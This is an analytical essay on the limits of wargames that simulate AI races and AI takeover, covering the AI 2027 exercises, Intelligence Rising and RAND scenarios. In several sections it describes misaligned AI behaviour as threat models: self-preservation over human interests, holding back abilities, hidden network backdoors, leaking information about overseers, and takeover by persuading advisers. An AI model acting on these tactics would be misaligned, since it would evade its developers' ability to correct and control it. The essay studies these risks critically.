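# Wargames about AI races and AI takeover: critiques and limits

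## What AI wargames are and what they are used for

In an AI wargame, people play governments, companies and sometimes an AI system in a race to build advanced AI or a crisis that such a system causes. No AI system has gained decisive power over human institutions against human wishes, an outcome researchers call an AI takeover, and no state has finished a race to build advanced AI. Wargames therefore rely on invented scenarios, and their critics and defenders mostly disagree about how much these scenarios can teach people about real events.

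That disagreement predates AI wargames. In 1964 Thomas Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games with two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in drafts they exchanged by internal mail. One of them, Robert Levine, republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

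Games about AI came much later. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) traces its game to a role-play that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried out in July 2017. In June 2024, US officials, AI developers and security firms rehearsed a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, which Axios described as the first joint simulation of its kind (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). AI companies now hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were privately gaming out the public and political backlash to a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat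 them as inevitable; Anthropic declined to comment. These exercises concern the aftermath of an incident, not a takeover, and since Curi describes no roles or rules, they may be closer to planning meetings than to wargames.

### The parts of a game, and one turn of it

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players take the roles of actors in a conflict or crisis, make decisions and face the consequences. The decisions and their consequences are the most important part of this definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) does not use an older NATO definition, which mentions rules, data and procedures, because it leaves out the players' decisions. NATO's later wargaming handbook includes those decisions, along with the friction that the rules introduce and the feedback that players receive.

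Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort wargames by size. The smallest is the decision game, which takes an hour or two. Participants read a prompt and answer questions about it, and their answers usually don't change the scenario. The largest is the full-scale wargame, which takes days to play and months to prepare. Between them is the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game that usually lasts a few hours and needs only one or a few people to run it. These people, called facilitators, present events and usually decide the results of the players' actions. Deciding those results, whether by rule, dice or judgement, is called adjudication. In large games, a separate team does this, known as the control team or "white cell".

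Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game for eight players. Two players lead the US government, as president and secretary of defense, and two lead the Chinese government. The other four play the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet and Tencent. A turn in this group's games usually represents a year or two.

A turn might open with the facilitator announcing that Alphabet has released a system that does most office work, and that unemployment is climbing. The players then negotiate. The American president offers Alphabet light regulation in exchange for a say over its research, while Alphabet's chief executive asks Tencent about slowing down together. Next, the teams choose their actions, some public and some secret, including what to research. Each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent" to divide among the projects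 on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier inventions unlock later ones. Every unit of talent on a project earns one roll of a die, so more talent makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The rest of the game is free-form and gives the facilitator far more to do. In an example Gruetzemacher and colleagues give from a later version of the game, the Chinese government launches a secret cyber operation to infiltrate Alphabet and steal its research. The facilitator decides the result by weighing the teams' scores for cyber power and perhaps rolling dice, then tells the Chinese players in private. Once every action has a result, the facilitator combines the results into a new state of the world and announces the public part of it, and the next turn begins. In a debrief after the last turn, the players learn what the others hid from them and can dispute the rulings.

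### Teaching, exploring, forecasting

People run such games for different reasons, and a game that serves one purpose well can be nearly worthless for another.

Teaching is the use that least requires a realistic scenario. A fire drill is useful even if the building never catches fire, and a minister who has once had to respond to a stolen AI model within ten minutes may be better prepared for a quite different emergency. Evidence that a game teaches would come from comparing what its players know or can do afterwards with what people know or can do after a lecture of the same length. Avin and colleagues reported that satisfaction appeared high and that most players wanted to play again, but this is little evidence of learning. Realism still matters because, as the UK Ministry of Defence points out, a game that overstates or understates the consequences of an event can leave its players with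 false lessons.

Exploration means looking for moves and chains of events that nobody had considered. Schelling's argument for it, which the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* repeats, is that no analyst, however rigorous, can draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him". An opponent can think of things the analyst would not. One run is enough to show that a chain of events is possible, provided that people who know the subject find each step credible, but it cannot show how often that chain would occur.

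Forecasting needs that frequency, and many in the field decline to claim that wargames provide it. The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames are not predictive and can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. Some evidence does favour role-play as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong on forecasting the decisions of parties to a conflict. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. When participants played the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the actual ones much more often. But these conflicts were between human parties whose decisions were available for comparison, and no such comparison is yet possible for a game about an AI takeover.

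These purposes can also conflict when designing a game. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes the American wargamer Francis McHugh, who advised in 1966 that a designer should make either giving players experience or giving them information the primary aim. In the AI game described above, Avin and colleagues compressed the timeline so that dramatic technological change arrives within a few years, partly because role-play suits large and uncertain changes and partly, they write, to make the setting more engaging and dramatic. That is sensible for teaching, but because the designers chose the pace, the games are not evidence of how fast real events will move.

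### One game or many

Most famous wargames ran only once. A Lawfare analysis argues that a one-shot game represents at best "a" potential future, not the most likely one, and that even games in a series often change too much between runs to be compared. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, divide analytical games into exploratory games, which examine a new problem, and games designed for repeated play, from which researchers can draw inferences. They still value single games for showing how and why players reached their decisions, and therefore call the debrief essential.

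Wargames that are run repeatedly use methods from laboratory science. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls this experimental wargaming. Researchers simplify the game until they can vary one thing, such as whether commanders have an AI adviser, and then run it dozens or even hundreds of times. If the groups with the adviser go to war more often, and nothing else differed, the adviser is the likely cause. Players' choices and dice rolls make each run different, so researchers need many runs to see a pattern.

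To isolate the adviser's effect, the researchers must strip out much of what surrounds a real decision, and the more they remove, the less certain it is that the effect would hold outside the game. Rautenbach acknowledges this tension and thinks good design can manage it, just as the strict rules of chess leave room for deep creativity. Unlike chess, though, a wargame has to resemble the real decisions it is meant to study.

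### The argument for transfer

Transfer is the degree to which what happens in a game holds for the situation that it represents. Anyone who moves from "this happened in the game" to "this is what would happen" relies on three premises, usually without stating them:

1. The players decide as the real actors would.
2. The game world responds to their decisions as the real world would.
3. The runs are numerous and varied enough to generalise from.

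One doubt about AI wargames is whether players behave like the people they portray. Avin and colleagues found that many participants had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but much less idea of the position of a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab. The wargaming researcher Andrew Reddie, speaking at ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament, listed among the open questions whether elites play differently from other people and whether the artificial setting itself changes behaviour. Defenders reply that a game at least puts people under pressure. According to Rautenbach, players whose choices have consequences behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do. That may well be so, but players could still behave differently from real decision-makers.

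The second premise depends on adjudication. In the early free-form games of Avin and colleagues, results depended heavily on what they call the facilitator's "world model", a set of beliefs about how AI, companies and states behave. They tried to keep those beliefs sound by following the research, and let players challenge them in the debrief. But a facilitator who believes that arms races end in disaster can turn many ambiguous moves into steps towards disaster without meaning to mislead anyone. A game is scripted when the designers' or facilitators' assumptions shape the outcome and the players' choices do not, and this can happen without anyone in the room noticing.

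The UK Ministry of Defence holds that multiple games, perhaps with different scenarios, starting conditions or players, support firmer conclusions. Variety matters as much as number, because a hundred games with one set of rules repeat any error in the rules. American games about Vietnam in the 1960s are an encouraging case. An article in War on the Rocks describes their findings as remarkably consistent across different players, situations and designs, and the first game foreshadowed a long war of attrition two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964. Such cases need some care, because people retell the games that came true. Admiral Nimitz, for example, said in 1950 that the Naval War College's games had left nothing in the Pacific war to surprise him except the kamikaze attacks. To judge how far to trust the method, one would also need to know about the games that pointed the wrong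 way.

A forecast needs all three premises, but exploration requires only that players act as some plausible actor might and that the world responds in some plausible way.

### Proud Prophet

Nuclear strategists have faced this problem for decades, since they have no nuclear war between states to study. Their best-known game is Proud Prophet, which the US Defense Department ran in 1983. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reconstructs it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. Several hundred officers and officials took part in twelve days of round-the-clock play. Schelling, who had proposed the game, led the control team. The secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's top general, John Vessey, made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins to hide their involvement from the players and the Soviet Union.

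The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn and a conventional invasion of West Germany. When the Soviet side started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team responded in kind. Both sides then escalated, first with nuclear strikes on ports and bridges across Europe and then with strategic weapons against military targets. They used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither believed the other. At the end Weinberger, following NATO doctrine, ordered a general nuclear strike, and the simulated death toll was half a billion.

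American plans had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. In the game, it did not. According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the exercise, Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected several strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons. Rautenbach also credits the game with helping to shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

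On the American side, the first premise held about as well as it ever will, because the real decision-makers made the decisions. American officials and analysts played the Soviet side, working from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so the game could not establish what Moscow would have done. It did show that the American plan failed against the Americans' own best picture of their opponent, and a single run showing that is a good reason to revise a plan. Jones adds that games in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly. The record is thin, because the official report is heavily redacted and his reconstruction relies mainly on Bracken, on Phillip Karber, who helped to create the game, and on a newspaper article.

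### What changes when one party is an AI

The umpires of 1983 knew roughly what a nuclear shell does to a bridge, and the Soviet team had war plans to work from. Players and facilitators in a game about AI takeover lack comparable information. One party is an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and whoever plays it has to guess at those goals and at how such a system would reason. Its abilities are also unknown, so when its player announces an attempt to hack a power grid or win over a general, the facilitator has no past cases from which to set the odds.

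Wargames also assume a pace of technological progress, and that assumption can decide the outcome before play begins. Governments have no time to negotiate a treaty if a decisive advance arrives in the second turn, but they may have had a decade if it arrives in the eighth. Avin and colleagues say that their game assumes fairly rapid progress, that experts disagree about this, and that they tell players so in every debrief.

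Evidence on how such games turn out comes from three sources. Organisers and participants have described exercises in which a person plays a misaligned or superhuman AI, including those of RAND and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of the role-play of Avin and colleagues, have recorded the patterns that recurred over 43 sessions. In model-played games, large language models make the players' decisions, notably in simulated nuclear crises.

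## People playing a misaligned or superhuman AI

In the best-known game of this kind, eight to 14 people spend about four hours playing out the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at every intellectual task. One of them plays the AI. The organisers have run the game more than 30 times, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, and players have included journalists, congressional staffers, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

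### How the exercise works

The game takes its starting position and pace from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until, by the end of 2027, they surpass humans at everything. Play begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that writes software better than any human programmer. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs its own version.

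A facilitator from the organisers' team runs the game. The players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese government and the chief executive of the leading AI company, and one player sometimes represents a whole community, such as AI safety researchers. Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months. The scenario makes the AI more capable every round unless the players stop it, whereas players in Avin and colleagues' game had to roll dice for each invention.

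Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described playing the AI in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). He began by rolling dice for the character's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. The organisers leave the AI's values to chance because they believe, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

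The other players may not know what the AI's player rolled. In one story that circulates among players, the American AI was secretly on humanity's side and kept holding back its abilities. Its human allies took this as proof that it was misaligned and were horrified. After the game, the AI's player explained that they had been aiming for a smooth transition.

Every game includes cyberattacks and most end with superintelligence, but the endings otherwise differ. The AI Futures Project reports that the AI follows human intentions in some games but not others, governments sometimes cede power to the leading company, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

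### How the games informed *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based the *AI 2027* scenario partly on earlier wargames, along with trend extrapolation and expert feedback. They cite about 25 tabletop exercises in the introduction and "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people, on their About page.

AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, but calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, as it is for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan, because working out a complete picture made its writers notice questions and connections they had missed. This reason supports using the games to explore possibilities, but not to estimate probabilities.

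The *AI 2027* scenario now sets the game's opening and pace, so players who arrive at the same crisis haven't independently confirmed its forecast. The organisers say they start in April 2027 because it is the last point in their scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", which means that all of the play takes place in the part of the forecast they trust least.

### Two games, two endings

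The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa has played two versions of the exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than Kwa expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as they expected the real actors to, and the AIs won easily.

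Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. In the first game, the United States could fall back on winning the race if talks failed, so China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the second, China had less computing power and little to offer an American government that didn't fear a takeover. China couldn't make up the gap by being more careful. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act.

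One run of each version cannot prove that the starting assumptions caused the different endings, because the AI's player draws new goals each time and the facilitator makes new rulings. But Kwa's account of the bargaining is credible even without the games, and it suggests that the result depends heavily on which government takes the danger seriously.

It doesn't follow that humanity's chances are even. To get odds from such games, one would need to add up, over every possible starting situation *s*:

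P(takeover) = Σ P(*s*) × P(takeover | *s*)

The first factor is the chance that the real world starts out as the game does, for example with a US government eager to pause. Running more games can't estimate this, because the organisers choose the start. The second factor is the chance of a takeover given that start. Many runs from the same start might give a rough estimate of it, if the game world responded as the real one would.

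Even the second factor is hard to estimate. War on the Rocks points out that players, adjudicators and the structure of the game all introduce variables, and that games push players towards action more than real life does. It adds that even a well-funded programme could not run enough games with human players to account for everything.

Games that keep ending the same way don't solve this. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* adapted the exercise for animal advocates, 19 of whom played it in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers wrote a new opening about livestock farming and cultivated meat, but all of their runs still moved towards war between the United States and China. This might mean that such escalation is hard to avoid, or that the adaptation kept the original game's race between two great powers and players responded predictably. Sentient Futures says that the game is not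 a prediction and was only as good as the participants' ability to model their characters.

### Playing something smarter than yourself

A person playing the role of a superintelligence can produce only plans that a human can think of, a problem that the person playing the president doesn't have. Similarly, a chess player can predict that a much stronger player will win, but not how, because anyone who could reliably predict the stronger player's moves would be just as strong. Adler acknowledges this limit on human players, writing that a real superintelligence could probably come up with better plans and that the AI should soon outgrow the abilities of the person playing it.

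In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leaders of an AI company restrict an advanced AI called Agent-4, which does little to stop them. A reader asked why Agent-4 had not hidden a way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights or leaked damaging information about the employees who wanted to restrain it. A co-author called this the best objection they had received so far. The co-author thought some of these moves were riskier than the reader did, but agreed that they were plausible and said that none had come up in the wargames, perhaps through "lack of imagination on the part of our players".

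The reader who thought of these moves was also human, so some of the gap comes from having one busy person play the AI. A reader of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's 2026 essay, suggested letting an online crowd play the AI together, since a crowd can consider far more options than one player. *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (Griffin and Riggs, 2024) describes a game in which a language model played the AI against six people who did not know that their opponent was GPT-4. A crowd would probably find more of the moves that people can find, but it still couldn't show what a much better planner would do.

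The facilitator already lacks past cases to judge by and must also rule on plans that are supposed to be superhuman. The game designer's essay is about a different game, *The Endgame*, which about 40 people played over three rounds. Players could declare almost any action, limited mainly by the game master's discretion, and the designer found that the hardest question was how to model the AI. Some players were not sure whether the AI team represented an autonomous superintelligence or human criminals using a powerful model.

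### One AI or millions

A second objection is that players make the AI too human. They give it motives they recognise, treat it as one character with one will, and let it act at a human pace. In Adler's game, the AI had the same 30 minutes a round as the president, although a real system could run thousands of copies of itself day and night during the months each round represented.

The criticism about motives is the weakest of these. A system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards, so the wish of Adler's character to survive need not be a human trait. In another of the organisers' games, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build more capable successors because they feared they couldn't control them. Having goals that a successor might not share is enough to explain that fear, even if it sounds human. People who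 discussed the game disagreed about whether real AIs would act this way. Some thought AIs would race ahead, as companies do, because another company's AI might do so anyway.

Treating the AI as a single character is harder to defend. One critic of Kwa's game argued that an AI's goals will come mostly from its system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives it) rather than its weights. If so, a single model could run as thousands or millions of AIs that are equally intelligent but have different goals. Reducing them to between one and four factions would leave out most of the conflict.

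An organiser replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In the game, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres all worked from essentially the same prompt. They made up 20% of all AIs at the start and at one point a little over half. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organiser argued that it was reasonable to model a few major factions and treat the rest as minor AIs that could cause trouble or shout warnings.

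This is a fair answer to the question of how many factions matter, but the percentages come from the game, so the answer depends on the assumption that computing power will stay this concentrated. It also doesn't settle whether a million copies with the same prompt would act as one. Each copy sees different information and does different work, and a human player who says "my AIs shut down the power grid" skips the question of how they agreed to do it. The AI's player in Kwa's game did have AIs with different prompts come into conflict, so the format can represent some disunity if the player thinks of it.

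### The lower-bound defence

Defenders can use Adler's admission to support their case. If a person of ordinary intelligence, playing the AI, finds a plan that defeats the other players, a smarter AI could find that plan or a better one. The human player's success would then be a lower bound on what the real system could achieve. *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (Kokotajlo, 2023) contains a related idea. It recommends a role-playing game whose players jointly act as a misaligned AI. Kokotajlo valued the game as a way to "red team" AI safety, searching for weaknesses by thinking like the attacker.

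The argument holds only if the plan would work in the real world. In a game, a plan can succeed for other reasons, such as the facilitator simply granting it. If the AI's player says that the AI takes over a drone factory and the facilitator, with six other actions to settle, agrees, the outcome reflects the facilitator's belief about drone factories. One participant in the AI Futures exercise wished for accurate responses to players' creative strategies, instead of rulings limited by how little time the game master had to decide.

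The human side may also play badly. After "Optimal China", Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought the Chinese side could have been bolder and might have done better by pressing for a deal early. If Kokotajlo is right, the AIs won easily partly because their opponent was weak. Real governments have large staffs and more than half an hour to think, but they are also slower and more divided than a couple of players.

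When the AI's player loses, the game shows even less, since a better planner might have won from the same position. Kwa's first game is a partial exception because the humans paused AI development before anyone built a superintelligence. That result depends less on the skill of the AI's player than on whether governments could agree on such a pause and enforce it.

The defence is strongest where each step of a plan can be checked outside the game. In "Optimal China", the AI sought power but kept within certain ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem. Kwa added that good tests for power-seeking or persuasion hardly exist, because realistic settings for them are difficult to build. Safety researchers can examine that weakness regardless of how the facilitator ruled, and a single game was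 enough to draw attention to it.

### Persuasion as a test case

Kwa's main lesson from the same game was that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion early on, when it was very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, every important person needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs then exploit any conflict between the humans they advise. Even an AI that accepts correction and follows its spec, the developers' description of how it should behave, can become dangerous if the people it influences rewrite the spec to suit its values. But Kwa doubted that real AIs will be as persuasive as they are in these games.

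*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a June study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The game assumes that an AI can out-argue skilled people, and these results show that doing so doesn't require superintelligence.

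*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a scheming adviser. In its November experiment, with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

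A misaligned AI adviser in Kwa's game would hide its purpose, much like the covert chatbot, whose influence was small. But a president who asks an AI about a crisis every day gives it many more chances to persuade than a user who sometimes mentions one economic policy, and the AI in the game grows more capable every round. Still, shifting an opinion or raising a donation is far from persuading an official to give up power or change another AI's rules, so a facilitator who rules that the adviser has won over the president is going well beyond the evidence.

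Unlike hacking, persuasion is something the AI's player can try on the other people at the table. If they give in, that is poor evidence about whether an AI could persuade a head of state, because it involved one person persuading another in an afternoon with nothing real at stake.

### RAND's exercises, in which nobody plays the AI

RAND avoids many of these difficulties by having no one play the AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise with two turns. Ten to 16 participants act as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

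In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are seizing factories. The agents have no known motives and never communicate. A prepared script sets out what they do.

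Smith and colleagues report on four runs, which began in spring 2025. Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw that the United States could hardly do both, and concluded that it needs a way to quickly identify the source of such an attack.

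In the second turn, participants in all four runs wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but disagreed about the role of civilians. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

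The AI never reacts to what the officials do, so no one has to imagine a superhuman mind, but the exercise also cannot test whether any response would work. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had already spread so far, but that conclusion was scripted, because the designers had decided how far it would spread. The finding about blame is more reliable because the exercise directly shows how people with relevant experience reason when they lack a crucial fact.

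Participants varied in relevant experience. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials, and the third had just one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted the scenario between runs, that their list of needed capabilities is not exhaustive, and that judging which policies are best will take many more runs. They call the report an initial view and plan to repeat the exercise with some of the missing capabilities in place to see whether those capabilities help.

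RAND has since expanded the series. In an undated post, Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior German, Dutch and French officials.

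Some requests recur across the scenarios. For example, players wanted a faster way to analyse AI threats both in the robot attack and in an earlier scenario in which China announces a crash programme to build human-level AI. A need that arises in such different crises is a better guide to investment than one that arises in a single scenario. But RAND's researchers set out to learn which capabilities participants wish they had, and people in a simulated disaster will nearly always wish for more information and better plans. The exercises can help officials decide what to prepare first, provided that someone checks whether what the players asked for would have changed the outcome.

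## What 43 games of Intelligence Rising can show

Intelligence Rising is the structured game that grew out of Avin and colleagues' role-play. Its designers ran it from 2020 to 2024 with much the same rules, for groups ranging from students to AI companies, so their record gives some idea of what recurs when different people play the same AI race.

The game keeps the technology tree and secret actions of the earlier role-play. Four teams of two or three people usually play the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. In each two-year turn, a team commits to at most two policy actions before it knows what the others have done. The facilitator decides the outcomes using each team's budget and its scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power.

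"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the tree and would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it can deploy its system, then rolls a die to determine whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds. If several teams deploy, each rolls, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

In one online game, the United States spent six years negotiating a treaty to stop most research into more capable AI. Alphabet then openly broke it. China, which had been building up cyber power since the first turn, attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California, and the American president responded with nuclear weapons. China still came out ahead. It spent years checking the safety of its own system before deploying it fully, and a die roll determined that the system was safe.

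### Three facilitators' recollections

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games, which took almost 200 hours to play. Three facilitators ran them. Shahar Avin took part in 20, James Fox in 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher in 15, and some games had more than one facilitator. All three helped design the game and write the study.

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led the collection of evidence and had not facilitated any of the games. The three facilitators separately answered questions about lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns of play and changes in their own views, then sorted their answers into clusters together. Saeri gave them the forms they had filled in after games to refresh their memories, but forms existed for only 17 of the 43 games. When the study says something happened "in most games", this is therefore the facilitators' shared impression, not a count. The facilitators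 acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and that their reflections are not independent because they exchanged lessons throughout the period.

Their recollections are mostly bleak. Technology companies almost always raced when research was public. They lectured governments on AI safety and then cut corners near the end. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When the facilitator secretly asked the parties to these agreements whether they would comply, at least one usually defected.

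No team delayed deployment, the last step, because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Games with a pause before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree often ended better, but the facilitators concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

### Which findings come from the rules

One way to test for scripting is to ask whether a different rule would have removed the finding.

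| What recurred | What the designers or facilitators supplied | Would a different rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead by design unless governments act early | Quite possibly |
| Global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 out of 10 by the fourth turn | New AI products create problems that lower the score until someone deals with them | Largely |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States | American attempts face extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | Largely |
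| American policy changes abruptly | A dice roll decides a US election every second turn | Partly, since players choose what a new president does |
| The Chinese government and company act as one | Nothing: the facilitator presents them as separate teams | No |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues included the rule about companies to show players what happens when regulators react too late. That may well be a realistic worry, but the games can't confirm it, because the designers built it into the rules. The limit of two policy actions also makes governments weaker than they are in real life, where ministries do hundreds of things in two years.

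The war in the online game above owed a good deal to the limit on actions and a hint from the facilitator. The American team had already used both of its actions when Alphabet broke the treaty. It had about two minutes to respond, and one of its players thought of sending troops into Alphabet only when it was too late. China's player had planned only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned privately that the world would condone military force.

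The apparent benefit of an early pause has a similar problem. In this game, a pause that everyone observes should help because it leaves time for safety research, which improves the odds on the final die. That rule reflects the designers' assumption that more research would make AI safer, which may be correct. Groups that agreed to pause had probably also built up more trust, which could have improved their endings in other ways.

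Even games with a strict, well-verified treaty usually ended with a dice roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that leaving humanity's survival to dice is "something that we should all find unacceptable". Dice are a reasonable way to represent what nobody knows, but the share of games that end in catastrophe depends heavily on the odds the facilitator sets. The three facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged the safety of an advanced system.

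Players representing the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu often spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together, without anyone telling them to. American companies also sided with their government, but they deceived it far more often than the Chinese companies did. No rule required this difference, so it shows what the players, most of whom were American or European, believed about China.

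### Zero delays in 43 games

How much can one infer from the fact that no team delayed? Suppose that a delay occurs in a fraction *p* of all games. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 43 games this gives 6.7%, so if the games were independent, the data would fit any true rate from zero to about 7%.

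They aren't independent, because a facilitator who makes delay sound pointless does so in game after game. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of games per facilitator, about 14.3 ignoring shared games, and *r* is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. Nobody has measured *r*. If it were 0.2, the 43 games would be equivalent to about 12 independent games, and the upper limit would rise to about 23%. The facilitators learned from one another, so they could also be treated as a single group. With the same *r*, that would leave fewer than five effective games and a limit of nearly 50%.

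The figure of zero delays in 43 games is also slightly uncertain. The facilitators offered the choice in almost all games, so the true *n* is somewhat below 43. The count also depends on the definition of a delay. In the online game, the Chinese team spent years on safety checks before full deployment. If that game was one of the 43 and those checks counted as a delay, the total would be one, and the limit for independent games would be about 11%. China had no serious rival left by then, which suggests that players rush because they are racing, not because they don't care about safety.

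These percentages all describe play in Intelligence Rising and are not direct evidence of what a company's board would do. A player who deploys in the last half hour risks only a bad ending to a game, and one who holds back may never find out how the story ends. Organizers could test how much of the haste comes from the format by adding several turns after the first chance to deploy, so that a cautious team could still win.

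### Who the players were

The facilitators found most groups by word of mouth, among people already interested in AI risk. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and only one in Asia. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

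This knowledge made their moves more credible. It also makes the absence of delays more surprising, since these players were probably more willing to wait than most people. But people who have read the same books and blogs tend to have the same ideas, so another 43 groups like them would add less evidence than 43 groups with more varied backgrounds.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that it wasn't clear whether confident portrayals were accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

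Two of the study's larger conclusions rest on these portrayals. One is that China takes AI safety at least as seriously as the United States does. The other comes from the three facilitators, who over the years became more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may have good reasons for that view, but watching mostly Western players portray China is weak evidence for it.

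The other conclusion is that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damages cooperation. The facilitators attribute the wide variation in how people played Republican presidents to real uncertainty about what such a president would do. The variation could equally come from players not knowing many Republicans. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher said that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". This match between the games and later events gives the game some support, though everyone who played between 2020 and 2024 already had Donald Trump's first term to draw on. Axios also presented the project as validating alarm about runaway competition, but games with a built-in race can't validate that.

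### Did the game predict anything?

The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately sped up the game's timeline of AI progress. By 2024 they found, "to our chagrin", that this timeline had been more accurate than their own expectations.

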